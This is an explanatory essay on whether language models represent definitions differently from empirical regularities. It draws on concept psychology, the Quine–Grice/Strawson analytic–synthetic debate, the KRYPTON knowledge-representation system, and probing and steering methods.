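# Representing definitions versus empirical regularities in learned AI systems

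## Definitions, regularities and how a language model holds knowledge

Most adults would agree that a triangle has three sides and that cars have radios. The difference between the two statements shows only when something doesn't fit. A figure with four sides is not a triangle, but a car is still a car after its owner removes the radio. The same difference exists among the features of a single concept. Having a grandchild makes a woman a grandmother, while grey hair is just common among grandmothers.

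Language models learn definitions and empirical regularities from the same text, which seldom marks which is which. Researchers have asked whether a trained model nevertheless treats the two differently, either in its internal numbers or in its answers, and whether anything useful depends on the difference. The question is hard because "distinguishing them" can mean several things, and because some philosophers, above all W. V. Quine, have doubted that there is a principled distinction between them.

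In this debate, a *definition* states what makes something an instance of a concept. An even number, for example, is one that is divisible by two. Traditionally, a definition is given as a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Laurence and Margolis (1999) illustrate this in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, a survey of theories of concepts, with the example of a bachelor. A bachelor must be unmarried, male and adult, and anyone who meets all three conditions is a bachelor.

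An *empirical regularity* is a pattern that holds in the world, or in the data, but does not determine what counts as an instance of a category. Even a pattern with no exceptions can be an empirical regularity. If every car on Earth had a radio, a car built tomorrow without one would still be a car.

Many regularities concern *typical features*, which most instances of a concept have but which do not make them instances. Grey hair is a typical feature of grandmothers. People have good reason to rely on such features, since they can see a woman's hair from across a street but not whether she has grandchildren.

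The definition and the typical features usually agree, so most examples don't show which of them a person or a machine is using. A grey-haired woman of seventy with six grandchildren counts as a grandmother either way. *Dissociating cases*, on which the two give different answers, are more informative. One is a 39-year-old with a newborn grandchild, who is a grandmother but lacks the typical features. Another is a kindly, white-haired woman who has those features but never had children. A good test includes both kinds, since a system that calls everyone a grandmother would get the 39-year-old right.

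Many everyday words cannot be used to test whether a system follows a definition or typical features, because it is unclear that they have definitions. The psychologist James Hampton asked people what belongs to ordinary categories and found a continuum with no obvious break between members and non-members. According to the Noba textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*, people just barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and just barely excluded sponges and tomatoes. If "vegetable" has no agreed definition, its typical features cannot conflict with one. This is one reason experiments in this area keep using numbers, shapes and family relations.

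### What people do with rules and typical features

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others found that people readily rank the members of a category by how good an example each one is, and that they recognise the better examples faster. For instance, people rank oranges as better examples of fruit than olives. Many psychologists took this as evidence for *prototype theory*, the idea that a concept is a statistical summary of the properties its members tend to have, and that something falls under the concept if it has enough of those properties.

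A simple formula shows how such a summary could produce the rankings. Laurence and Margolis present a widely used measure of similarity, due to the psychologist Amos Tversky:

Sim(I, J) = a·f(I ∩ J) − b·f(I − J) − c·f(J − I)

I is the category's list of features and J is the item's. The formula adds features on both lists and subtracts features on only one; a, b and c weight these parts, and f weights the individual features. In the worked example, "bird" has six features and every weight is 1. A robin has all six and scores 6 − 0 − 0 = 6. A chicken has one and lacks five, so it scores 1 − 5 − 0 = −4. If the mind checks features one by one and keeps a running total, the robin also reaches the threshold for "yes" sooner, which would explain the difference in speed.

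Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested whether a graded ranking shows that a concept has no definition. They applied Rosch's procedures to four categories from the earlier research (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four with undisputed definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). In the first experiment, participants rated how good an example of its category each item was. The second measured how quickly people verified that an item belonged to its category. In both, the well-defined categories showed the same pattern as the others. Participants rated 8 a better even number than 34, and they were quicker to confirm that 8 is even.

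In the third experiment, the researchers asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree, then gave them the rating task. All the participants said that a number is either even or not, but they still rated some even numbers above others.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that if a procedure gives the same result for fruit and for plane geometry figures, it cannot reveal how either concept is built. Laurence and Margolis think this goes a little too far. They argue that the ratings may well reflect a stored prototype, as long as we don't assume that a prototype implies degrees of membership. They distinguish properties that people take as evidence of membership in a category from those they take to constitute membership. A person can notice that a robin shows more of the usual signs of being a bird than an ostrich does and still believe that both are fully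 birds. Several psychologists have built *dual theories* on the same idea, in which people use typical features to identify things quickly and a slower "core", closer to a definition, when they have time to think.

If a language model gives a higher probability to "8 is even" than to "34 is even", that alone is no evidence that the model lacks the rule for even numbers, because people who know the rule show the same pattern.

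Children's use of words suggests that the balance between the two kinds of knowledge changes with age. Frank Keil and Nancy Batterman (1984) studied this using short stories in which a word's definition and its typical features gave different answers, as Mollica and Piantadosi describe in *Logical word learning* (2021). For "grandpa", one story described a nice old man unrelated to the child, and another described a parent's evil father. The younger children, who averaged five years and seven months, were more likely than the older ones, who averaged nine years and nine months, to accept the nice old man as a grandpa and less likely to accept the evil father. Children's understanding of "taxi" changed in a similar way, from a yellow car with checkered signs to a car that people can hire. Keil and Batterman called this change the characteristic-to-defining shift. It was incomplete even in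 the older group, where some children still made mistakes.

The shift from typical features to definitions can result from a single learning process given more data, so it does not necessarily mean that a second, definitional store of knowledge has developed. Mollica and Piantadosi built a computer model that learns kinship words by searching for logical rules, with a preference for simple ones. They interviewed people about their actual relatives to give the model realistic examples. Nobody programmed the shift into the model, but it appeared when the examples included both concrete features, such as a person's looks, and abstract relations.

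Even adults who know a definition do not always apply it. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) that educated adults often deny that scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, are triangles, and that some classify 798 as odd. The errors also appeared in untimed tasks and among people who could state the rule in full, so neither time pressure nor ignorance of the rule explains them. Barncard (2013) describes a particularly clear case in *Even or odd*, a university news report. Participants considered a contest open only to grandmothers, in which every entrant had the same chance of winning. They tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

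A sizeable minority of participants in Lupyan's research also said that 400 is more even than 798, which is hard to reconcile with the unanimous verdict that Armstrong and colleagues obtained. The wording may explain some of the gap, since people are more likely to recall the rule when asked about evenness in general than when asked to compare two particular numbers, which draws their attention to the numbers themselves. Lupyan argues more strongly that human thinking only approximates rules and never fully abstracts from the details of the case. If he is right, the purely definitional core in the dual theories is an idealisation.

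Reaction times give his view some support, though they can also be explained by interference between digits. Heubner, Cipora and colleagues (2018), in *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account*, played spoken two-digit numbers to speakers of English, German and Polish, who pressed a key for odd or even. They proposed that people place numbers on a continuum, with powers of two at the "very even" end and primes at the "very odd" end. One clear effect was that people answered faster when both digits had the same parity, as in 48 or 73, than when they differed, as in 32 or 45. This held after controlling for the size of the number and the frequency of the word. But the 3 in 32 may slow people down as they apply an intact rule to the 2, without making 32 seem any less even to them. The same interference would account for 798, which begins with two odd digits.

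All this complicates using people as a standard for machines. A language model that sometimes lets typical features override a definition falls short of an ideal rule-follower, but it may do about as well as an educated adult.

### How a definition can turn into a measured fact

A statement's status can also change over time while its wording stays the same. In 1742 the Swedish astronomer Anders Celsius proposed a temperature scale with two fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water, a hundred degrees apart. (He put 0 at boiling and 100 at freezing; others soon reversed it.) For the next two centuries, "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", at standard air pressure, helped define the degree. A thermometer that read 98 in water boiling at that pressure was faulty, and no reading could have counted against the statement.

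In 1954 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body that decides on units, redefined the temperature scale using absolute zero and the triple point of water, the one temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together. It set the triple point at exactly 273.16 kelvins, or 0.01 °C. The boiling point was no longer fixed by definition and had to be measured. Careful measurement puts it at about 99.97 °C. Since 2019 the definition has used an exact value for the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, so laboratories now have to measure the triple point too.

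Scientists changed which statements they used to fix the meaning of "degree" and which they left open to correction, but water behaved the same throughout. Even under the old scheme, only the boiling point at standard pressure was part of the definition. That water boils at about 93.4 °C at an altitude of 1,905 metres was always an empirical finding. A researcher who wants to label "water boils at 100 °C" as a definition or a regularity therefore needs to know the date and the convention. If a language model is trained on textbooks from several decades, its training data contains the sentence in both roles.

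### From text to probabilities

A language model begins as a program with billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, and no knowledge. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next *token* in a text, which is a word or piece of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable, which lowers the average of −log P(correct token) over trillions of positions. Chatbot developers then train the model further on example answers and with rewards for good ones, but by then it has acquired most of its general knowledge.

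This objective contains no term for truth, let alone for truth by definition. The model receives both "A triangle has three sides" and "the car has a radio" as strings of tokens to predict. If it learns to treat them differently, that is because doing so helped it predict text or, later in training, earn rewards.

Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

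Researchers often work with *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

Surprisal is easy to measure when a model's probabilities are accessible, but it can easily be misread. Total surprisal rises with sentence length, and rare words raise it regardless of what the sentence means. People also leave out what seems too obvious to write down, so an obviously true sentence can be improbable. Experimenters deal with these problems by comparing sentences that differ in a single word, or by measuring only the last word after a fixed beginning. Even then, high surprisal shows that a continuation is unexpected, but not whether the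 meaning of the words rules it out or what it describes is just rare.

### Layers, hidden states and directions

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of *layers*. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer revises that list, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The list for a given token at a given layer is a *hidden state*. A fairly small model, with eight billion weights, might have 32 layers and about 4,000 numbers in each hidden state.

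A standard layer contains an *attention block* and an *MLP block* (for "multilayer perceptron"). The attention block moves information between positions in the text. In "my father's mother", it can bring information about "father" to the position of "mother", where the model needs it to identify a grandmother. The MLP block works on each position separately. Its units respond to particular patterns in the hidden state and output numbers. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use much of what earlier layers contributed.

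Information in a hidden state tends to be spread across many entries, none of them labelled "three-sided" or "usually has a radio", so researchers look for it with geometry. They treat a hidden state of 4,000 numbers as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A *direction* is a line through that space along which some distinction varies. One common way to find a direction is to average the hidden states for a few hundred sentences of one kind, such as definitions, and subtract the average for sentences of another kind, such as regularities. The difference is an arrow from the second average to the first, and researchers score a new sentence by how far along the arrow its hidden state lies.

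### Probes, steering and AUROC

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read a property off hidden states. The usual version computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits w and b on sentences with known labels, leaves the language model itself untouched, and then tries the probe on sentences that it has not seen. Success shows that the hidden states contain enough information to tell the two groups apart in this simple way. It does not show that the model uses the information, any more than a doctor's ability to read a patient's age from an X-ray shows that the patient's bones consult their age.

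*Steering* tests for use. While the model is processing text, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state,

h′ = h + αv

and watches whether the output changes. If a push towards "definition" makes a model less willing to allow exceptions to "cars have radios", the direction has some causal influence on that judgement. The size of α matters, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt the model's output. A careful experiment therefore also tries random directions of the same length.

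Studies often report a probe's performance as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that, given one random item from each of two groups, the probe gives the higher score to the item that should have it, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe that should score definitions higher gives three definitions 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three regularities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The definition scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe has the order backwards.

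AUROC has an advantage over plain accuracy when the groups differ in size. If 90 sentences out of 100 are regularities, a probe that answers "regularity" every time is right 90% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC does not show which difference between the groups the probe has detected. If all the definitions are about triangles and all the regularities are about cars, a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 by separating the two topics.

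## Whether there is a real difference between definitions and facts

If there is no real difference between truths about meaning and truths about the world, a language model that treats them alike makes no mistake. Philosophers call the first kind *analytic* and the second *synthetic*. An analytic statement, such as "Bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, whatever the facts are. A synthetic statement is true because of how the world is. On this scheme, definitions and whatever follows from them are analytic, while empirical regularities and one-off facts, such as Brutus's killing of Caesar, are synthetic.

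By the middle of the twentieth century, many empiricists, notably Rudolf Carnap, relied on the distinction to explain how people can know logic and mathematics without observing anything. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) objected that nobody had explained "analytic" without circularity, and that the way evidence bears on our beliefs rules out a boundary between definitions and facts.

### The circle of analyticity, synonymy and necessity

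Quine divides the statements that philosophers generally accept as analytic into two sorts. The first sort are truths of logic, such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married", provided that "no" and "un-" keep their meanings. The second sort includes "No bachelor is married", which would be false if "bachelor" meant "plumber". It becomes a truth of logic only when we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". This second sort depends on the meanings of ordinary words, and to explain it we first have to explain synonymy.

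Quine thinks dictionaries can't explain what makes two expressions synonymous, because their entries presuppose synonymy. A lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two expressions alike. Quine allows one exception, a new abbreviation that somebody introduces expressly to stand for a longer phrase.

Quine argues that we can't explain synonymy as the ability to swap two expressions without turning a truth into a falsehood, unless we already understand what makes a statement analytic. Suppose that every animal with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language with only ordinary predicates and logical words, swapping "creature with a heart" for "creature with a kidney" would then never make a true statement false, yet the two phrases differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would expose the difference. "Necessarily,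 every creature with a heart has a heart" is true, but it becomes false if "kidney" replaces the second "heart". However, "necessarily" in this sense applies only to analytic statements, so using it to explain synonymy assumes the notion of analyticity, which synonymy was supposed to explain.

Carnap's artificial languages have explicit "semantical rules", and one could call a statement analytic if it is true according to those rules. Quine replies that this picks out a list of statements without explaining what makes them analytic, since a logician could put any truths on the list.

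Researchers who build test sets for language models face this circularity when they label each sentence as a definition or a regularity. If they justify a label by saying what "must" be so, or what a word "really means", they have only restated the label.

*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) argues that Quine asks for too much. He wants a strict definition of "analytic" that uses no related terms, and hardly any important word has one. Nobody can define "morally wrong" without using "blameworthy" or a related term, yet few people conclude that "morally wrong" is senseless. The paper also argues that Quine's exception undermines his case. If he understands synonymy when somebody creates it on purpose, it is odd for him to find it unintelligible everywhere else. Grice and Strawson compare this to understanding how one thing can fit another only if somebody made it to fit.

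Grice and Strawson's main positive evidence was that people who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely apply them to the same statements, including statements they have never met before. They argued that a memorised list could not produce this agreement, so the words must mark some difference. Grice and Strawson cited no survey, and they acknowledged that the argument is limited because philosophers who shared a mistaken theory of language might also agree while being wrong about what they were detecting. A classifier that correctly sorts new sentences into definitions and regularities provides the same kind of evidence, with the same limit.

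They also offered a way to explain the distinction without using the terms in Quine's circle. Suppose a man claims that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult theory in mathematical logic. His listeners won't believe him, but they know that hearing the child explain the theory and answer questions about it would change their minds. If he claims instead that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he is neither joking nor describing a medical oddity, they stop understanding him. No child he could produce would prove him right, and at most his listeners would learn what he had meant by "adult".

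This explanation rests on the difference between disbelief and incomprehension, which an experimenter can look for in behaviour. But incomprehension is a fallible sign. A physicist in 1850 might well have found it unintelligible that two events could be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, yet this turned out to be true.

### Statements that face experience together

In his second argument, Quine objects to the account of analytic statements as those that experience confirms no matter what happens. He thinks this account misdescribes how experience confirms any statement.

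1. A single statement predicts nothing by itself. Predictions come from many statements together, including assumptions about instruments, observers and logic.
2. When a prediction fails, we therefore have a choice about which statement to give up.
3. We can keep any statement we like if we make large enough changes elsewhere, for instance by pleading hallucination.
4. We can also give up any statement. Some physicists and philosophers had proposed dropping the law of the excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics.
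5. So if "analytic" means "true come what may", any statement can have that status and none is guaranteed to keep it.

For Quine, definitions and facts differ only in degree. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses would naturally give up the belief that there are brick houses there. Beliefs about logic or mathematics are less closely tied to any particular observation, and we revise them last, because changing them would force changes throughout the rest of our beliefs.

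Grice and Strawson accepted that people might give up any statement, but denied that this abolishes the distinction between definitions and facts. People can give up a sentence either by admitting that it was false or by changing what its words mean. Scientists did the second with "Water boils at 100 °C" when they changed how they defined the degree, which made the boiling point something to measure. On this view, a statement is analytic if people cannot reject it without changing what its words mean. Grice and Strawson also argued that synonymy makes sense even if experience tests statements only in groups. Two statements can count as synonyms if, given the same background assumptions, the same experiences support or undermine them to the same degree.

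This reply needs a way to tell a change of meaning from a change of opinion, but Quine's doubts about the difference between definitions and facts apply equally to that distinction. Grice and Strawson conceded that in some scientific cases it might be pointless to ask which had changed.

### Bachelors and energy

Hilary Putnam thought physics was full of such cases. In *The Analytic and the Synthetic* (1962), he distinguished words with a single criterion, such as "bachelor", from "law-cluster" terms, such as "energy", whose meaning depends on many laws.

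Newtonian physicists took the kinetic energy of a body to be ½mv², and they could reasonably have called the formula a definition. In Einstein's theory of relativity it is

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

The Newtonian and relativistic formulas for kinetic energy give almost the same results at everyday speeds, but at half the speed of light the Newtonian figure is about 19% too low. Physicists dropped the Newtonian formula but went on talking about the same quantity, because energy also appeared in many other laws, such as conservation of energy, and these kept the concept stable. It would be strained to say either that physicists had just started talking about a different quantity or that the old formula had only ever been an observed pattern.

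Nothing comparable could happen to "bachelor". People can tell whether a man is a bachelor only by finding out about his marriages, and no laws about bachelors could conflict with that test. Someone who starts calling married men bachelors has changed the word's meaning without discovering anything. Putnam therefore thought that Quine was wrong to deny the distinction altogether but right that it is of little use in philosophy or science, except perhaps in linguistics, according to the summary in *Changing the subject* (Shapiro, 2018).

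Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, wrote that "bachelor" can be defined outright, as "man who has never been married", but that the overwhelming majority of general names cannot. Even for "bachelor", Putnam and Quine gave different definitions, though both thought it had one, at least for the purposes of an example. Quine's "unmarried man" includes divorced men, whom Putnam's definition excludes.

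Putnam's cases also affect how we should want a model to treat definitions. A model that treated ½mv² as immune to evidence because a textbook calls it the definition of kinetic energy would be worse at physics. Treating the definitions of "bachelor", "triangle" or "even number" that way does no harm.

### Brown cows and inferential role

Some theories of meaning seem to need the distinction that Quine rejected. On one popular theory, a word's meaning is its *inferential role*, the set of inferences that people are disposed to draw with it, such as the step from "Rover is a dog" to "Rover is an animal". The theory suits language models, at least those trained only on text, because they learn each word from its relations to other words, without perceiving what it refers to. The theory tends towards *holism*, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words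 in the language.

In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, the philosophers Fodor and Lepore objected that inferential roles do not combine as meanings do. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and the way English joins them. This property, called *compositionality*, explains how people understand phrases they have never heard. But if someone believes that brown cows are dangerous, the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the phrase's role for that person, although it follows from neither word.

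Treating inferences as probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the probability that a cow is dangerous and the probability that a brown thing is dangerous don't determine the probability that a brown cow is dangerous. For example, a world might contain 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with ten brown cows counted in both groups. If nine of those ten are dangerous and nothing else is, the probability of being dangerous is 0.9% for a cow, 0.9% for a brown thing, and 90% for a brown cow.

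A defender of inferential role could say that only analytic inferences belong to a word's meaning. This would include the inference from "cow" to "animal" and exclude the one from "brown cow" to "dangerous", but it relies on the analytic–synthetic distinction, which Quine said nobody could draw. Fodor and Lepore conclude that three popular claims cannot all be true: that meaning is inferential role, that meaning is compositional, and that there is no principled analytic–synthetic distinction. They regard compositionality as beyond dispute, so they conclude that one of the other two must be false. They doubt that a distinction of degree would help, because it would seem to make compositionality a matter of degree too, and people would then only "sort of" understand new sentences. But they admit that nobody has shown a graded account to be impossible.

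In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) point out that a language model learns "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, from text that doesn't mark which is a definition and which is a factual claim. They take this to support Quine's doubts about the distinction, and to weaken an objection that, as they read it, assumes the distinction is clean.

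Arai and Tsugawa's appeal to Quine is a weaker reply to Fodor and Lepore than they suggest. Fodor and Lepore's argument does not require a real distinction between definitions and facts, since they claim that anyone who rejects the distinction must give up either inferential role or compositionality. Arai and Tsugawa give up strict compositionality, following the philosopher Robert Brandom in holding that language is only "quasi-compositional". Their position is consistent, but they still have to explain how models cope with so many new combinations of words.

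The point about unlabelled text is also weaker than it looks, and Arai and Tsugawa did not test it. Training text doesn't mark which words are verbs or which verbs are in the past tense, yet models learn both. A model may likewise have learned to distinguish definitions from facts, even though nobody labelled them.

### Sharp and graded knowledge in one network

Grammar provides the best evidence that a network can learn sharp categories from unlabelled text. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that models combine graded knowledge, which is spread over many units, with "near-discrete" knowledge, where a small part of the network has a causal role in handling one identifiable piece of linguistic information. Linguists have usually assigned these two kinds of knowledge to rival theories.

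In one study, researchers changed the value of a single unit in a translation system as it processed the word "supported", and the French translation switched from past to present tense. Other studies found components that link a pronoun to the noun it stands for. But the roles of such components are only approximately distinct. When researchers disabled the components that GPT-2, an early language model, used to supply the right name at the end of a sentence, other components partly compensated, and most of the model's attention components had more than one function.

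Nearly all of Boleda's evidence concerns grammar, and she places word meaning on the graded side, with examples such as the slight difference between "fast" and "swift". She does not claim that models represent definitions sharply and regularities loosely. Whether a distinction is sharp is also separate from whether it is definitional. The definition of "bachelor" includes "adult", which has a blurry boundary. Hearts and kidneys could occur together without exception, and this would still be a fact of biology.

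### Whether models build meanings out of parts

If a network built the meaning of "king" out of parts such as *male* and *royal*, the parts would look much like a definition, and Quine's opponents would have some evidence for their view. Noam Chomsky had long maintained that the existence of analytic truths is an empirical question that research on language could settle. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether recent discoveries inside language models have settled it in this way. He is a holist about these models, and thinks they capture a word's meaning through its closeness to other words in a high-dimensional space, with no need for basic parts.

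The discoveries come from *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks with many units that learn to reconstruct a language model's hidden states. A penalty discourages them from using more than a few units at once. Researchers then label each unit, or *feature*, based on the texts that activate it, with labels such as "references to salt".

Grindrod shows that features need not be parts of the meaning a hidden state carries just because a handful of them together can rebuild that state. Someone could print every English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips and rebuild many words from shared strips, without learning anything about what the words mean. The features also make poor building blocks of meaning. In a random sample from one small model, he found features for roofing materials, sports injuries and a particular keyword in computer code.

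The set of features also changes with the size of the autoencoder. A small one might learn five features: circle, square, red, blue and green. A larger one can reduce the sparsity penalty by learning six, one for each coloured shape, because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two. Similarly, a feature for women's names can become one for women's names other than "Lily" once "Lily" has its own feature. These changes result from the method, so they are not evidence that the model defines a blue square as a single idea.

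Grindrod concludes that features are points in the network of meanings, just as words are, and that holism stands as long as there are countably many of them. This condition matters because features are directions in a continuous space, where another direction always lies between any two. He relies on a plausible intuition, rather than a measurement, that nothing meaningful lies halfway between the feature for salt and the one for air conditioning.

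His case against the view that meanings are built from components is stronger than his case for holism, but neither shows whether a model distinguishes definitions from facts. The link between "triangle" and "three sides" could have a special status in a network even if "three sides" is not a component of "triangle". Under holism, a word's meaning depends on its links to other words, but some links could still do more than others to determine what the word applies to.

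### What survives Quine's argument

Quine granted that people are readier to revise some beliefs than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a position that goes further but still respects Quine's point about revision. On this view, some claims are true because of what words mean now. We can tell because we cannot describe a coherent case in which a three-year-old is an adult. It may still be rational to revise those claims later, so a definition fixes a concept only for the time being.

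Even if the distinction between definitions and facts is graded and many words fall near the middle, we can still ask whether an AI system treats some of its beliefs as settling what counts as an instance of a concept and others as open to correction by the facts. How firmly the system holds a belief is not enough to tell which kind it is. A model may hold "the Earth orbits the Sun" more firmly than any definition of "bachelor", even though the first is an empirical discovery.

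A more informative test is to see what else changes when a belief changes. If a system learns that manufacturers have stopped fitting radios, it should expect fewer radios but still call the new vehicles cars. If it learns that a club's rules use "bachelor" for any man who lives alone, it should count a married man who lives alone as a bachelor under those rules, but still believe he is married. Quine's argument does not rule out this test, since he accepted that people can give an expression a meaning by explicit agreement.

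## What separate storage would mean and how to test for it

Long before language models, programmers built AI systems that kept definitions and facts in separate stores. People entered each definition and fact by hand and chose which store it went in, so there is little doubt about what "separate" meant. These systems are a useful comparison for systems that learn from text, where nobody chooses where anything is stored.

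### Systems with two stores

Many early AI programs represented knowledge with *frames*, structured lists of a concept's properties. A frame for "family" might list one male parent, one female parent and some number of children. In *Krypton*, a 1983 magazine article, Brachman, Fikes and Levesque pointed out that people read such a frame in two ways. Some took it to state the fact that every family has these members, while others took it to define the word "family" without claiming anything about the world. The factual reading made it hard to form a phrase such as "a family with no children". A programmer could only create a new frame called "childless family" and add that such families have no children, as if this were an incidental fact like both parents having jobs.

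Brachman, Fikes and Levesque built a system called KRYPTON to keep the two readings apart, and described it earlier that year in a conference paper, *KRYPTON* (1983). Its *TBox*, short for terminological box, holds terms built from other terms, such as "a person with at least three children". Its *ABox*, or assertional box, holds statements that use those terms, such as "Every person with at least three children owns a car". KRYPTON can work out from the TBox alone that anyone with at least three children has at least one child, and facts about cars don't affect that conclusion.

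A knowledge base of four lines is enough to show the difference:

1. TBox: A parent is a person with at least one child.
2. TBox: A grandmother is a woman with at least one child who is a parent.
3. ABox: Every grandmother has grey hair.
4. ABox: Ruth is a woman, and her child Daniel is a person with a child.

Daniel has a child, so by line 1 he is a parent. By line 2 Ruth is therefore a grandmother, and by line 3 she has grey hair. If a user asks whether every grandmother has grey hair, the ABox answers "yes". But if the user asks the TBox whether "grey-haired person" covers everything that "grandmother" covers, the answer is "no", because line 2 doesn't mention hair. KRYPTON answers the two questions differently because the first is about the world and the second is about the terms.

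Changing the two kinds of line also has different effects. If it turns out that Ruth has brown hair, somebody has to drop line 3, but Ruth is still a grandmother. If somebody rewrites line 2 to require at least two children who are parents, KRYPTON can no longer infer that Ruth is a grandmother, although nothing about Ruth has changed. Its answer becomes "unknown", since she may have other children whom nobody has entered.

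A definition and an ordinary fact can have the same form. A user could tell the ABox that an animal has a heart if and only if it has a kidney, and KRYPTON would treat this as an ordinary fact even though it looks just like a definition. Brachman and colleagues noted that most logic-based systems wrote their definitions as "if and only if" statements, and so could not distinguish them from accidental truths of the same form.

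KRYPTON's designers defined the separation by what a user can tell the system and ask it, and they hid the data structures from users. Brachman and colleagues gave examples of mistakes people make when they can see the structures. Counting the entries directly under "rock" does not reveal how many kinds of rock there are, because "large grey igneous rock" can have an entry alongside "igneous rock". The number of links between "bachelor" and "person" reflects only how the programmer happened to build up the term. Anyone who measures distances between a language model's hidden states risks a similar mistake.

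KRYPTON also has many descendants. Patel-Schneider, who worked on its successor KANDOR, traces a line from KRYPTON to *description logics*, a family of formal languages for defining concepts and reasoning with them. The best known is OWL, the standard ontology language for the web. These languages kept the names TBox and ABox but moved the boundary between them. In the usage of Baader, McGuinness and colleagues, in *The Description Logic Handbook*, the ABox contains only facts about named individuals, for example that Mary has a child called Peter. The TBox can contain general statements of any kind, including these two:

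Grandmother ≡ Mother ⊓ ∃hasChild.Parent

Grandmother ⊑ GreyHaired

The top line defines a grandmother as a mother who has at least one child who is a parent. The bottom line is the old ABox statement that every grandmother has grey hair. With both in the TBox, a user who asks whether "grey-haired" covers "grandmother" is now told "yes". The system still has two stores, but they separate general knowledge from particular facts, and its answers no longer distinguish definitions from regularities. The same could be true of a neural network, so finding two distinct stores in a model would not establish what each one is for.

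Other programmers of the period had done the opposite and made every property a default. Their typical elephant had four legs, and for a three-legged elephant the program cancelled that property. Brachman (1985), in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, warned that this makes exceptions easy but composite descriptions impossible, since their meaning has to come from their parts. A concept made up only of cancellable defaults excludes nothing, so it can't serve as a definition. If "has a grandchild" is just another default of "grandmother", a program can cancel it, along with grey hair and every other property, and still have a "grandmother". The phrase "grandmother with brown hair" would then no longer pick out any particular group of women, because "grandmother" would require nothing.

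Brachman's warning applies to any system that learns from statistics. A language model might link grandmothers very strongly to grandchildren and less strongly to grey hair, yet hold both links as defaults that differ only in strength. To show that the model has a definition, a researcher would need evidence that the link to grandchildren also differs in function.

### Five kinds of separation

A language model has one set of weights and no TBox, and its users give it both definitions and facts as text. A claim that it "keeps the two apart" can therefore mean at least five different things.

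| Claim | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour | When the definition and the typical features conflict, the model's answers follow the definition | Ask about dissociating cases of both sorts, such as young grandmothers and grey-haired women without children |
| Decodability | The hidden states contain information about whether a statement is a definition or a regularity | Train a probe on statements about some concepts and try it on others |
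| Different directions | The model encodes truth by definition along one direction and truth in fact along another | Find each direction separately, compare them, then remove one and see whether a probe can still read the other kind of truth |
| Different components | Definitions depend mainly on some parts of the network and regularities on other parts | Disable parts of the network and see which kind of knowledge suffers |
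| Independent change | Somebody can alter one kind of knowledge and leave the other intact | Edit a regularity and retest the definition, then do the reverse |

A network could distinguish definitions from empirical regularities without storing them separately. Suppose somebody writes definitions and facts in a notebook in no particular order and puts a red dot next to each definition. A reader can tell the two apart, treat them differently and correct one entry without changing the rest, even though the definitions have no section of their own. A network's hidden state could similarly mark which statements are definitions. A probe would then detect the difference even if the same components handled both kinds of statement.

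A probe could sort definitions from regularities perfectly even if the model has just one direction for truth. The model could use that direction to separate true statements from false ones of both kinds, and use another to mark which kind of statement it is processing. Decodability therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the truth of definitions and regularities along different directions. Researchers can check this with *erasure* methods, which remove the information along a direction from the hidden states.

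The angle between two directions is weak evidence on its own. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction. So two directions may look unrelated just because the researcher estimated both badly. One safeguard is to split the definitions into halves and estimate the direction from each half. If the two estimates don't align, their angle to the direction for regularities means very little.

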